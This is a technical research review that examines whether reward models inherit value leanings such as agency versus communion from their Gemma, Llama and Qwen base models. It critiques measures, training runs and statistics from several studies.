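The gap between "Freedom" and "Love" increases with the size of the Gemma model for every Llama model. It also increases with the size of the Llama model for every Gemma model, with one exception. Christian and colleagues conclude that the effect seems to grow with scale. But MWLR depends on probability, so a model that concentrates its probability on fewer answers can produce a larger gap even if it ranks the answers in the same order.

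Suppose that Gemma gives "Love" 50%, "Freedom" 30% and "Hope" 20%, and that Llama gives them 30%, 50% and 20%. The MWLR gap between "Freedom" and "Love" is 0.41. Squaring Gemma's probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 makes Gemma more certain, giving 66%, 24% and 11%. The order of the words is the same, but the gap rises to 0.65. If Llama's probabilities are squared and rescaled as well, the gap rises to 0.91.

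The published scores allow a partial check, because the three comparisons in the table above use the same Llama model. When Llama's probability for a word is fixed, MWLR always rises as Gemma's probability falls. The score for "Freedom" must therefore have risen because the larger Gemma models give it a lower probability. The scores alone don't determine the probabilities, but Gemma's can be calculated from an assumed value for Llama's. The next table assumes that Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 30%.

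| Gemma model | MWLR for "Freedom" | Implied probability in Gemma | Implied JSLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.504 | 1.2% | 0.113 |
| 9B | 0.830 | 0.12% | 0.106 |
| 27B | 1.294 | 0.005% | 0.104 |

Between the 9B and the 27B model, MWLR for "Freedom" rises by 56%. If Llama says "Freedom" in 30% of replies, Gemma would hardly ever say it at either size, so a user would notice no difference. The Jensen–Shannon measure, which also recovered all ten authority words when the template matched, would hardly change. (Assuming 50% for Llama gives different probabilities but the same conclusion.) This part of the growth comes from MWLR itself, because its log ratio has no upper limit as one of the probabilities approaches zero. It makes up most of the increase at the larger sizes. From 9B to 27B, "Freedom" accounts for 0.464 of the 0.489 increase in the gap between these two tokens.

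The score for "Love" changes mainly between the 2B and the 9B model, and formatting may be part of the reason. Between the same two models, the score for the token that starts bold type goes from −0.506 to −0.007. If Llama gives that token a probability between one in 100 million and one in 1,000, Gemma 2 2B must give it between about 6% and 19%. The 9B model starts far fewer replies in bold, which leaves more probability for plain words such as "Love". The 2B model might produce "Love" just as often, but in bold.

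Concentration probably isn't the whole explanation. If the larger Gemma models had only put more probability on "Love", every word they rarely produce should have lost probability, and its MWLR against the same Llama model should have risen. Of the twelve tokens in the top 15 on Llama's side in all three comparisons, eight score higher against Gemma 2 27B than against Gemma 2 2B, but four, including "Friend", score lower. The score for "Beauty", which has no obvious connection to agency, also grew by a larger factor than the score for "Freedom".

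The direction of the difference is more certain than its growth, because the sign of MWLR depends only on which model gives the token the higher probability. Researchers could test for growth by adjusting each model's temperature (a setting that spreads or concentrates its probabilities) until every model's probabilities for the answer are equally spread out, then comparing the gaps again. Reporting JSLR alongside MWLR would also help.

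### From language models to reward models

Both methods compare two language models without using a reward model. They show that Gemma and Llama differ in the same direction as the reward models built on them, which is what inheritance predicts, but they can't show how much of Gemma's leaning a Gemma-based reward model keeps. Any leaning that Gemma and Llama share cancels out in the comparison, however strongly both reward models inherit it. Some of the difference in probabilities could also come from the language models' heads, which developers discard when they build a reward model.

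How a model computes a reward also affects what it learns. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary reward models, which it calls explicit, with implicit ones based on the log ratio. Both kinds started from the same language models and learned from the same preference pairs with the same loss.

One of their theorems concerns one-token answers, the kind used in exhaustive token search, and assumes that training leaves the body of the model unchanged. In the implicit model, each token has its own list of output weights, and the loss for a preference pair depends only on the weights of the two tokens in it. Training that prefers "freedom" to "wealth" therefore changes only those two tokens' weights. Two tokens that never appear in the training pairs keep equal rewards throughout training, so the model's accuracy in choosing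 between them is exactly 50%. An explicit reward model applies one shared list of weights to the hidden state of every answer, so if "liberty" has a hidden state similar to that of "freedom", its score rises too.

The result was even starker when the body was not frozen. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree, using four hand-written versions of each. Both reached 100% accuracy on these answers. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models stayed at 100%, but the implicit ones dropped to about 2%, much worse than guessing. Learning to favour some expressions of agreement had lowered the scores of others below those of disagreement.

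The difference was smaller and not always in the same direction when the researchers used real preference data and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | new examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | the same kind, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
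| UltraFeedback | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | new examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit reward models rely more on the exact tokens in an answer than explicit ones do. The reward that turns Gemma into Llama isn't a trained reward model of this kind, so their accuracy figures don't apply to it directly. But it uses the same log ratio and also depends on exact wording. "Freedom" scores 0.504, while "Lib", probably the start of "Liberty", scores 0.041. An explicit reward model might give the two words much closer scores.

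Since implicit and explicit rewards can diverge this much, it is informative that both show more agency in Llama and more communion in Gemma. But with two families and one contrast between values, two unrelated measures would agree on the direction half the time by chance. Comparing more families would make a coincidence less likely. For example, five base models can be ordered in 120 ways, so if the language models and the reward models built on them came out in the same order, it would be hard to attribute the match to chance.

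## Relating one reward model's scores to its own base model

Measuring how much of a base model's leaning a reward model keeps requires comparing the reward model with the model it was trained from, preferably on full-length answers. Three studies offer baselines for this comparison: a language model's probabilities, an earlier version of the reward model, and the model from which preference training started.

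### Whether rewards follow the base model's probabilities

Fein and colleagues measured the probability that each of ten language models assigned to 4,800 answers, then checked whether more probable answers got higher rewards. The answers come from a public dataset of 2,400 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. Twenty-four language models generated the answers, so the sample covers many styles.

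The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which makes long answers look less likely than short ones. The researchers therefore divide the log probability by the length of the answer. They count length in bytes, the units in which computers store text, because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens:

s(m, x, y) = log P(y | x) under model m / number of bytes in y

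This is the negative of the per-byte cross-entropy, so a higher value means a likelier answer. To isolate what is particular to one model, the researchers subtract the median of the other nine:

Δs(m, x, y) = s(m, x, y) − median of s(p, x, y) over the other models p

For example, if Llama gives a 400-byte answer a log probability of −200, or −0.50 per byte, and the median for the other models is −0.56 per byte, then Δs is 0.06 and the answer is more typical of Llama than of the others. The last step is a Spearman correlation, which compares the answers' ranking by Δs with their ranking by reward. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

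The three Skywork reward models are the most informative because they share a training pipeline. Judging by their names, their base models are Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B, all among the ten language models. The table shows the correlations, with each reward model's own base model in bold. The margins of error are 0.02 to 0.03.

| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 0.6B |
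|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | **0.19** | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.17 | **0.06** | 0.08 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.10 | 0.15 | **−0.05** |

If reward models inherited a preference for text to which their base model assigns high probability, the bold figure in each column should be the highest. This is true only for Llama, whose lead over the larger Qwen-based model is within the margin of error. The other two bold figures are the lowest in their columns. Matching each reward model with its own base model gives a total of 0.20, and each of the five other possible matchings gives a total at least as high.

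The correlations show a faint sign of inheritance by model family. The Llama-based reward model's correlation with Llama is 0.125 higher than its average correlation with the two Qwen models. For the Qwen-based reward models, the same difference averages 0.075. The gap of 0.05 is in the expected direction, but it is small and based on three reward models.

The other two reward models in the study don't strengthen the case. One, from the Allen Institute for AI, has a correlation of 0.11 with its apparent base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The other is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a network that reads text but doesn't generate it, so it wasn't built on any of the ten language models. Its correlations with them average 0.10 in absolute value, in the middle of the range for the other four reward models (0.08 to 0.12). All five reward models correlate most strongly with Qwen2.5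 7B Instruct (0.18 to 0.37), although none of them was built on it.

A reward model's preference data may matter more than its base model. Skywork's Llama-based reward model has correlations of −0.18 and −0.21 with two Llama 2 chat models, which come from the same developer as its base model. The OpenAssistant reward model, released in 2023, has correlations of 0.14 and 0.16 with them. If newer preference data pair old models' answers with better ones, newer reward models would learn to give the older style lower scores, regardless of their base model.

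Fein and colleagues found that the correlations stayed significant when they used different averages, units of length and sets of language models. These checks don't address the fact that the correlations pool answers to different prompts, and the zero point of the scores may differ between prompts. If a reward model gives high scores to all answers to programming questions, and Qwen is relatively good at predicting code, the two measures will correlate even if the reward model ignores style when it compares two answers to the same question.

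The researchers make the same objection to an earlier correction for length bias, which cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 in pooled data. But among answers to the same prompt, the average correlation was 0.116 with the correction and 0.10 without any correction. The style data contain two answers per prompt, so the researchers could remove the problem by correlating the difference in Δs with the difference in reward.

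### Whether reward models prefer their own lineage's answers

Malik and colleagues instead compared scores by which model wrote the answer. They collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and scored them with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. For each prompt, they turned the scores into ranks, then averaged the ranks for each language model.

If Qwen writes better answers, reward models of every lineage should rank them higher. To account for such differences in quality, Malik and colleagues compared how the three groups of reward models ranked the same model's answers. Each group ranked answers from its own base model, or from a close relative, higher than the other groups did. The researchers describe the preference as slight but statistically significant.

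The preference remained when they separated the reward models by training data, but the data also mattered. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which include answers written by a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's answers higher than models trained on Skywork's data did.

Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models built on Llama did. Both groups descend from the same pretrained Llama, so at least part of the preference for their own lineage must come from the base model's later training.

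This fits the small family-level difference in the Skywork correlations better than it fits the individual figures. The two studies also measure different things, since an answer can be likely under Qwen without resembling what Qwen would usually write. Malik and colleagues had many more reward models to compare, which makes a slight preference easier to detect.

Lineage had a larger effect when Malik and colleagues used reward models in reinforcement learning. Training with a Tulu-based reward model raised an instruction-tuned Tulu model's average score on nine tasks from 54.1 to 60.4. Two Llama-based reward models, trained on the same preference data with the same learning rate and number of epochs, raised the same model's score only to 54.5 and 55.8. Yet the Llama-based reward models did better on the benchmark and at picking the best of 16 answers.

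Fein and colleagues suggest that style sensitivity could be part of the reason. A Llama-based reward model might reward a Tulu model for sounding more like Llama rather than for answering better. Or a Tulu-based reward model may be better at distinguishing between a Tulu model's answers. The scores on the nine tasks can't separate these explanations.

### Whether researchers can remove the preference for a style

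If a reward model represented style in a simple way, researchers could delete that information and see which leanings remain. Fein and colleagues tried this kind of deletion on several biases. To find the direction that represents length, for example, they collect hidden states for long and short versions of correct answers and subtract one average from the other. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction p. They then remove the part of any new hidden state h that lies along p:

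h′ = h − (p · h)p

Since the reward is w · h + b, the new score is

r′ = r − (p · h)(w · p)

The correction is large only if the answer has a lot of the property (p · h) and the head gives the property a lot of weight (w · p).

The correction worked well for length and for expressions of uncertainty. Before it, the Allen Institute's reward model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one in 81.2% of maths problems when the correct answer was concise, but in only 56.2% when it was wordy. Afterwards, the figures were 81.9% and 75.5%. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. With the correction, the change was between −1.8 and +3.6 points for every model. Position bias, the tendency to favour an option because of its place in a list, fell significantly in some models but not in others.

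The correction did not fix sycophancy, here meaning agreement with whatever answer the user suggests. On maths questions, it reduced the Allen Institute model's agreement with correct suggestions from 96.3% to 27.6% and raised its agreement with incorrect ones from 75.6% to 88.7%.

Fein and colleagues also classify model style as resistant, but their evidence is less direct. They trained a classifier to detect each property from the hidden state, removed the direction it used, and trained another. They measured each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen example with the property higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

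| Property | AUC before removal | AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Uncertainty | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Position | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.53 |
| Model style | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.62 |

The classifiers detect style less reliably than length, which suggests that no single direction captures style. But removing one direction eliminates most of what they do detect, as it does for length. This fits poorly with the researchers' view that style is spread over many directions. A more convincing test would remove the style direction from the reward model and then recalculate the correlations with Δs.

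### Comparing rewards before and after training on a dataset

A preference for familiar text need not involve values. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied values more directly by asking which properties of an answer raise its reward, and how training on one preference dataset changes this. They used 160,800 preference pairs that Anthropic had collected to make chatbots helpful and harmless.

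The study compares two OpenAssistant reward models, both built on DeBERTa. The earlier one learned from three datasets about skills such as summarising, and the later one also learned from Anthropic's. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the intended targets. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, that a reward model might learn by accident.

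A regression then estimates how much each feature adds to the reward:

r = a + β₁·f₁ + β₂·f₂ + … + error

Each f is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The constant a differs for each preference pair and accounts for whatever its two texts have in common, including the prompt. Each β is a "feature imprint", the number of points a feature adds when the other features stay the same. Because of the constants, the imprints depend only on pairs whose texts differ in some feature.

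The researchers ran the regression once with the earlier model's rewards and once with the later model's. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if two answers differ only in harmlessness, the harmless one has a 30% chance of being preferred under the earlier model and an 89% chance under the later one. The two models' rewards cover similar ranges (14.0 and 14.7 points), so a change of unit probably explains little of this, and it cannot explain the change of sign.

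Revel and colleagues also calculated a "reward shift" for each pair. They treated the two rewards as the coordinates of a point and measured the angle at the origin between the points before and after training. This measure is less reliable because the zero point is arbitrary. If the rewards are 1 and 0 before training and 11 and 10 afterwards, the model's preference hasn't changed, but the angle is 42 degrees.

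"Alignment resistance" is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people rejected. It was 26% after training on Anthropic's data. The table divides the pairs by whether each model's preference matched the human choice, and shows how often GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched that choice.

| Earlier model agreed | Later model agreed | Share of pairs | Agreement of GPT-4 Turbo's labels |
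|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 48% | 86% |
| no | yes | 26% | 74% |
| no | no | 18% | 34% |
| yes | no | 8% | 47% |

Where the reward model kept disagreeing with people, GPT-4 Turbo usually disagreed with them too. Revel and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes partly from noise in the dataset, not entirely from a failure of training. But the two models could also misjudge helpfulness in the same way, so their agreement doesn't prove the people wrong.

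The third measure, "alignment robustness", tests whether rewards change when texts are altered in ways that shouldn't matter. The researchers had texts rewritten, for example in a more positive tone, and scored them again. Positive rewrites often increased the reward model's disagreement with people.

*SEAL* measures what a dataset teaches a reward model, rather than what the model inherits from its base. The earlier model had already learned from other data, so its imprint of −0.85 for harmlessness could come from those data, from DeBERTa or from both. Using DeBERTa before any reward training wouldn't separate these sources, because the reward head would still be random. But the method would work across base models. Researchers could train reward models from Gemma and Llama on the same data, label full-length answers for agency and communion, and compare the imprints.

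### Comparing an implicit reward with its reference model

Models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) do have a usable baseline, because their implicit reward is the log ratio between the trained model and the reference model it started from. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2024) uses this implicit reward to study bias against transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people. It covers 16 models from the first Llama generation and from Pythia, an open family made for research. The models come in four sizes, each with four versions: pretrained, instruction-tuned, DPO applied to the pretrained model, and DPO applied to the instruction-tuned model.

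The researchers took 15,600 pairs of stigmatising sentences from WinoQueer, a dataset based on the experiences of LGBTQ+ people. Both sentences in a pair make the same claim, for example that a group is unfit for professional work, but one is about a gender-diverse group and the other about a binary gender group. The selection rate is the share of pairs in which the sentence about the gender-diverse group gets the higher implicit reward. Without bias, it should be about 50%. The researchers then correlated these selections with the reference model's log ratio for the two sentences.

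In a separate test, the models continued 90,000 prompts such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and a classifier identified negative continuations. The output gap in the table is the percentage of continuations about gender-diverse people that were negative minus the same percentage for people with binary genders.

| Model | DPO started from | Output gap before DPO | Output gap after DPO | Selection rate | Correlation with reference |
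|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | pretrained | 14.7 | 10.9 | 57.7% | −0.01 |
| Pythia 2.8B | instruction-tuned | 14.6 | 14.7 | 50.7% | −0.37 |
| Pythia 6.9B | pretrained | 11.3 | 8.0 | 71.6% | −0.18 |
| Pythia 6.9B | instruction-tuned | 12.5 | 15.5 | 61.0% | −0.13 |
| Llama 7B | pretrained | 7.0 | 6.8 | 83.5% | 0.19 |
| Llama 7B | instruction-tuned | 10.2 | 13.6 | 77.7% | 0.12 |
| Llama 13B | pretrained | 3.9 | 9.5 | 74.4% | 0.21 |
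| Llama 13B | instruction-tuned | 12.3 | 13.1 | 91.5% | 0.08 |

Ovalle and colleagues interpret a positive correlation as a sign that the trained model preserves the reference model's bias, and a lack of correlation as a sign that no explicit transfer took place. But the implicit reward doesn't contain the bias that a model simply keeps. Let b be the reference model's log ratio for a pair and c the change that DPO makes to it. The trained model's log ratio is b + c, and the difference in implicit reward is

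(b + c) − b = c

Suppose b is 2, so the reference model gives the sentence about the gender-diverse group 7.4 times the probability of the other one. If DPO reduces the log ratio to 1.8, the trained model still gives it 6 times the probability. But c is −0.2, so the implicit reward is higher for the other sentence and the pair counts as unbiased.

We would therefore expect a correlation of zero if a model kept all of its bias and DPO made unrelated changes. Positive correlations, as in the Llama models, mean that DPO tended to exaggerate existing differences, and negative ones, as in most of the Pythia models, mean that it tended to reduce them. The instruction-tuned Pythia 2.8B illustrates the problem, since its selection rate after DPO is close to 50% but the gap in its outputs is as large as before.

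The selection rates are evidence about training. In seven of the eight cases, DPO raised the probability of the stigmatising sentence more often for gender-diverse groups than for binary ones, although a search for related terms found only about 1,300 examples in the three preference datasets. The effect may have come from those examples or from how the models generalised from the rest of the data, and Ovalle and colleagues didn't try to separate the two.

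The output gaps don't always move in the same direction as the selection rates. DPO on the pretrained Pythia 6.9B reduced the gap even though the selection rate was 71.6%. Choosing which group an insult fits is a different task from writing about a person, so a bias can show up in one but not the other.

Later work also suggests that these results may not extend to ordinary reward models. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards depend more on exact wording than ordinary reward models do, and the sentences in each WinoQueer pair differ only in the name of the group. Scoring the same pairs with ordinary reward models built on Llama and Pythia would show whether the pattern holds for them too.

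### Telling shared values from shared style

Of the three methods, only the likelihood correlation compares an ordinary reward model with the language model that supplied its weights. *SEAL* can identify the properties a reward model favours but can't trace them to the base model. The implicit reward can show that training strengthened or weakened a bias, but it can't detect any bias that training left unchanged.

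A likelihood correlation doesn't show why the two models agree. Subtracting the panel's median removes most of the effect of good text being likely under any competent model, but it doesn't separate shared values from shared style. An answer may be unusually likely under Llama because of its content, its phrasing or both.

Researchers could separate them by varying content and wording independently. For the question about the job in a distant city, they could have Llama write one answer in favour of the career and one in favour of family, then have Gemma paraphrase both. In an invented example, a Llama-based reward model gives these scores:

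| | Llama's wording | Gemma's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Career | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Family | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The reward model scores Llama's wording 0.4 points higher than Gemma's regardless of the advice, and scores the career answer 0.3 points higher regardless of the wording. If Llama also assigned the highest likelihood to career advice in its own wording, correlating the reward scores with Llama's likelihoods would combine the two effects.

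To link either effect to the base model, the researchers would have to repeat the test with a Gemma-based reward model trained on the same preference pairs. Suppose that model preferred Gemma's wording but also favoured the career answer by 0.3 points. The style preference would then have changed with the base model, while the preference for careers could have come from the training data or from something Llama and Gemma share.

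## Following the base-model gap through reward model training

In a controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B IT in the same way. The experiment also shows how the gap between them develops during training.

### How the researchers trained the models

The researchers used two preference datasets that don't overlap. Skywork v0.2 has about 77,000 pairs. Unified Feedback has about 850,000, from which they took samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000. Each run went through its pairs twice, with 16 pairs per step, the Bradley–Terry loss and a learning rate of 0.00001.

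Most of each model's weights never changed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + (a/r)·B·A

Training adjusts A, B and the new reward head. The rank r limits the change to r independent directions, and a sets its scale. In these runs r was 32 and a was 64.

The researchers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and ran an exhaustive token search on each. They then looked at the ranks of the agency and communion words that are single tokens in both vocabularies. Here they drew these words from the full list of 963, which includes verbs and adjectives as well as nouns.

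### The gap narrows, then stays

With the Skywork data and the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Llama-based model ranks agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based model does. The gap is widest at the first checkpoint, narrows over the first four, and then stays roughly the same until training ends at step 9,578. Christian and colleagues show this in a graph but don't report a significance test for it.

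The paper presents the persistence of the gap as its crucial result. But the 9,578 training steps make two passes through the data, with the first ending at about step 4,789. Most of the flat stretch therefore falls in the second pass, which contains no new pairs. This makes the gap's persistence less impressive than if it had lasted through 70,000 new pairs.

The trajectory analysis also omits the negative questions that served as a control in the dictionary analysis. Running the search on "the worst thing ever" at each checkpoint would show which of the two narrowed.

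The researchers picked out the value words whose ranks changed most between the first and last checkpoints. In the Gemma-based model, "choice" rose while "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers" fell. In the Llama-based model, "compromises", "marriages" and "families" rose while "accuracy" and "decision" fell. The two models' value rankings seem to have moved towards each other.

Some of this could happen even if training taught the models nothing about values. A word near the top of a list has more room to fall than to rise. If the Gemma-based model starts with its communion words high and its agency words low, random reshuffling will mostly push the first group down and the second group up. It would also shrink the gap between the two models, because the initial lead of one word group over the other would drift towards zero in each model. A fairer check would be whether agency words rose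 more than communion words that started at the same rank.

The highest-scoring tokens don't quite match the pattern in the typical ranks. At the last checkpoint, the Gemma-based model's top five are two spellings of "wonder", two of "sonder", and "Possibility". The Llama-based model's top five are "groot" (Dutch for "large" or "great"), "LOVE", ".SUCCESS", "LIFE" and "imagination". So the best-known contrast from the public models, "love" for Gemma and "freedom" for Llama, doesn't appear at the top of the controlled pair, and the only spelling of "love" there is in the Llama-based model's list. The gap in these runs is spread across the ranks of many words, most of them some way below the top, so it may affect a chatbot less than the graph suggests.

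### What the first checkpoint shows

By the first checkpoint, the model has already trained on 16,000 comparisons (1,000 steps of 16 pairs), about a tenth of the whole run and a fifth of the first pass. The researchers' smallest run, with 13,000 pairs, lasts only about 1,600 steps.

A gap at step 1,000 therefore already reflects both the base model and the preference data. It may have been wider at step 100 and shrunk since, or it may have been small and grown if the two models first learned different things from the same pairs. Among the saved checkpoints, the gap is widest at the first one, but there are none from the first tenth of training.

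Measuring at step 0 wouldn't help, because the new head is still random. It is as likely to have weights w as −w, and flipping the sign reverses the whole ranking. Chance therefore determines whether agency or communion ranks higher at step 0.

The random head can also distort the features a model learned in pretraining, because the early updates to the body depend on the head's weights, which are arbitrary at first. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, cite earlier theoretical work showing this distortion and report seeing it in preference learning too.

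Researchers could get a better starting point by saving checkpoints much earlier, for example after 30, 100 and 300 steps, or by freezing the body and training only the head on the preference pairs. With the body frozen, the ranking would use only distinctions already present in the base model, and researchers could compare it with the ranking after the body has changed as well. It would still depend on the preference data, as any reward model's ranking does.

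### What Kendall's tau adds

Christian and colleagues also compared each checkpoint's ranking of tokens with the same model's final ranking. At checkpoint 4,000, Kendall's tau was about .75 for the Llama-based model and .85 for the Gemma-based one, so about 87.5% and 92.5% of token pairs, respectively, were already in their final order.

This shows that the rankings had largely settled, but not where they came from. Tau would be just as high if the preference data had completely overwritten the base model's leanings by step 4,000, since the ranking would still change little afterwards. Tau also has to approach 1 as training ends, because the last comparison is between the final ranking and itself. If the learning rate fell during training, as it does in many recipes, that alone would have made the rankings settle.

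Either the ranking or the gap can settle without the other. In the Llama-based model, one in eight token pairs changed order after step 4,000, while the typical ranks of agency and communion words hardly moved. Tau covers the whole vocabulary, and the value words are a tiny part of it.

To study inheritance using tau, researchers would have to compare different models at the same checkpoint. If two Llama-based models trained with different random seeds agree with each other more than either agrees with a Gemma-based model, and still do at the end of training, then the base model has had a lasting effect.

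### Whether more data closes the gap

The runs on different amounts of data suggest that the gap can close. Christian and colleagues report that more data reduces the gap, while the source of the data makes little difference. They add that about 100,000 pairs or more seem necessary to overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma. The table shows how long each run lasted, calculated from two passes at 16 pairs per step.

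| Dataset | Pairs | Steps | First 1,000 steps as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Feedback | 13,000 | about 1,600 | 62% |
| Unified Feedback | 27,000 | about 3,400 | 30% |
| Unified Feedback | 53,000 | about 6,600 | 15% |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 9,578 | 10% |
| Unified Feedback | 106,000 | about 13,250 | 8% |

Training on more pairs also takes more steps, so the gap could be smaller in the largest run because the model saw more varied examples or because its weights were updated more times. The Skywork trajectory is some evidence against the second explanation, since more than 5,000 further steps changed the gap little there. Training on 13,000 pairs for 16 passes would test this directly, because it takes about as many steps as two passes through 106,000 pairs.

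The claim that the source matters little also needs checking. No Unified Feedback run used 77,000 pairs, so the Skywork models can only be compared with runs that had about 30% fewer pairs or 38% more. The estimate of 100,000 is based on one pair of models at the end of the series. The researchers used only an eighth of Unified Feedback, so three further doublings would use up the dataset and show whether the gap stays closed.

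The number of preference pairs that set agency against communion probably matters more than the total number of pairs. Researchers could count dictionary words in the preferred and rejected answers to find the pairs that favour one value over the other. Adding a few thousand of these pairs might close the gap faster than adding 50,000 others, and removing all of them would show whether the gap still narrows when no pair directly favours either value.

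The effect of more data also depends on how much training can change the model. Yang and colleagues trained reward models on Gemma 2B with the body either frozen or trainable, and tested them on new examples from Unified Feedback. Increasing the training data from 40,000 to 400,000 pairs raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.1% with a trainable body, but left it almost unchanged with a frozen one (63.9% and 63.8%).

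LoRA is a middle ground between freezing the model's body and training all its weights. Christian and colleagues also used a low learning rate in these runs, one-twentieth of the rate they used with LoRA to teach Gemma to favour authority words. The gap might therefore close with fewer pairs if they trained all the weights or raised the learning rate. It might not, though, because 32 directions per matrix could be plenty for a change this simple. Repeating the 77,000-pair run with full training would settle much of this question.

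### Qwen and the regularised models

Two further comparisons make the gap look more durable. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, and these favour communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based models do. On the Skywork data, the gap between Qwen and the other two doesn't narrow and may widen. It remains after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

The Qwen-based model went through the same training and kept its lead, which is evidence against ranks simply drifting towards the middle during training. It also means that 100,000 pairs isn't a general threshold. If the data pulled every model towards the same values, all three should have converged, but only two did.

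The Qwen result is hard to interpret from single answers, though. At the final checkpoint, the model's five highest-scoring tokens are "ERCHANTABILITY" (apparently part of "merchantability", a word from software licences), "Create", "Learning", "help" and "Creators". Without the dictionary scores, a reader would probably not describe the model as strongly communal.

The second comparison uses the models by Yang and colleagues, who publish under the name Ray2333. A large gap between their Llama-based and Gemma-based models remains after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their method, mentioned earlier, trains the base model's language head and the new reward head together:

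loss = (1 − α)·(Bradley–Terry loss) + α·(text-generation loss)

The text-generation loss in the paper's preferred version is −log σ(β·log π(y | x)), where y is the preferred answer and π is the probability from the language head. This loss is low when the model can still write good answers. The two heads share the same hidden states, so training the body to score answers better can't remove what it needs to write text.

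Christian and colleagues note that it would take a more targeted experiment to show whether this preserves the base model's leanings. The models differ from the in-house ones in other ways too. According to Hugging Face, the Gemma-based one was trained in two stages. The developers first trained a regularised model from Gemma 2 2B IT on a large mixture of open preference data, then trained that model further on Skywork v0.2. The second stage raised its RewardBench score from 81.0 to 88.4, so training was still changing the model considerably. Christian and colleagues describe this stage as ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

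An easy test would be to score the value words with the Gemma-based and Llama-based models from both stages and see whether the gap narrowed once the regulariser was removed. Yang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the regulariser, using the same base model and data as FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an existing reward model trained without it. If the regulariser preserves Llama's leanings, their model should favour agency more than FsfairX does.

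Christian and colleagues conclude that pretraining leaves value biases that "cannot be readily overcome via preference modeling". Their Llama–Gemma runs don't support a claim that strong, since an eighth of one public dataset was apparently enough to overcome the biases. The Qwen runs support it better. Either way, the biases matter in practice, because many developers train on fewer than 100,000 pairs, and some of the gap remained at that scale.

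### How much could be chance

The researchers fixed the random seeds so that others could reproduce their runs exactly, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary with different seeds. The seed affects the starting values of the head and the LoRA matrices, and usually the order of the data. The paper reports no runs with other seeds, so each point in the data-quantity series appears to come from one model.

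*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of LoRA training, treats repeated runs of one recipe as the control condition, because the spread among them is what a researcher would see if an intervention did nothing. The variance between its training runs was about twice the sampling variance that error bars usually describe. Researchers can't assume that the spread will be the same size in another study. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated its training of three language models with three seeds, and the typical standard deviation of one measure of political agreement ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 depending on the model and the training method.

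Reward models may be especially sensitive to the random initialization of their reward heads when they score single words. Training corrects a random head only on the distinctions that the preference pairs cover, and pairs of full-length replies provide little direct training on how to rank "teachers" against "accuracy". In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), researchers trained ten reward heads separately on the same frozen Gemma 2B with the same data. The variance of the ten scores for an answer averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2 points. That may overstate the disagreement, because some of the variance could come from shifts that affect every answer to a prompt equally.

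In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that could separate differences inherited from the base model from those due to chance. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, that differed only in their random seed. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, the 25 were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points.

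They agreed much less about other answers. When one reward model selected the answer it scored highest from a set, reward models from the same pretraining run scored that answer higher than those from other runs did. For both summaries and chatbot replies, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

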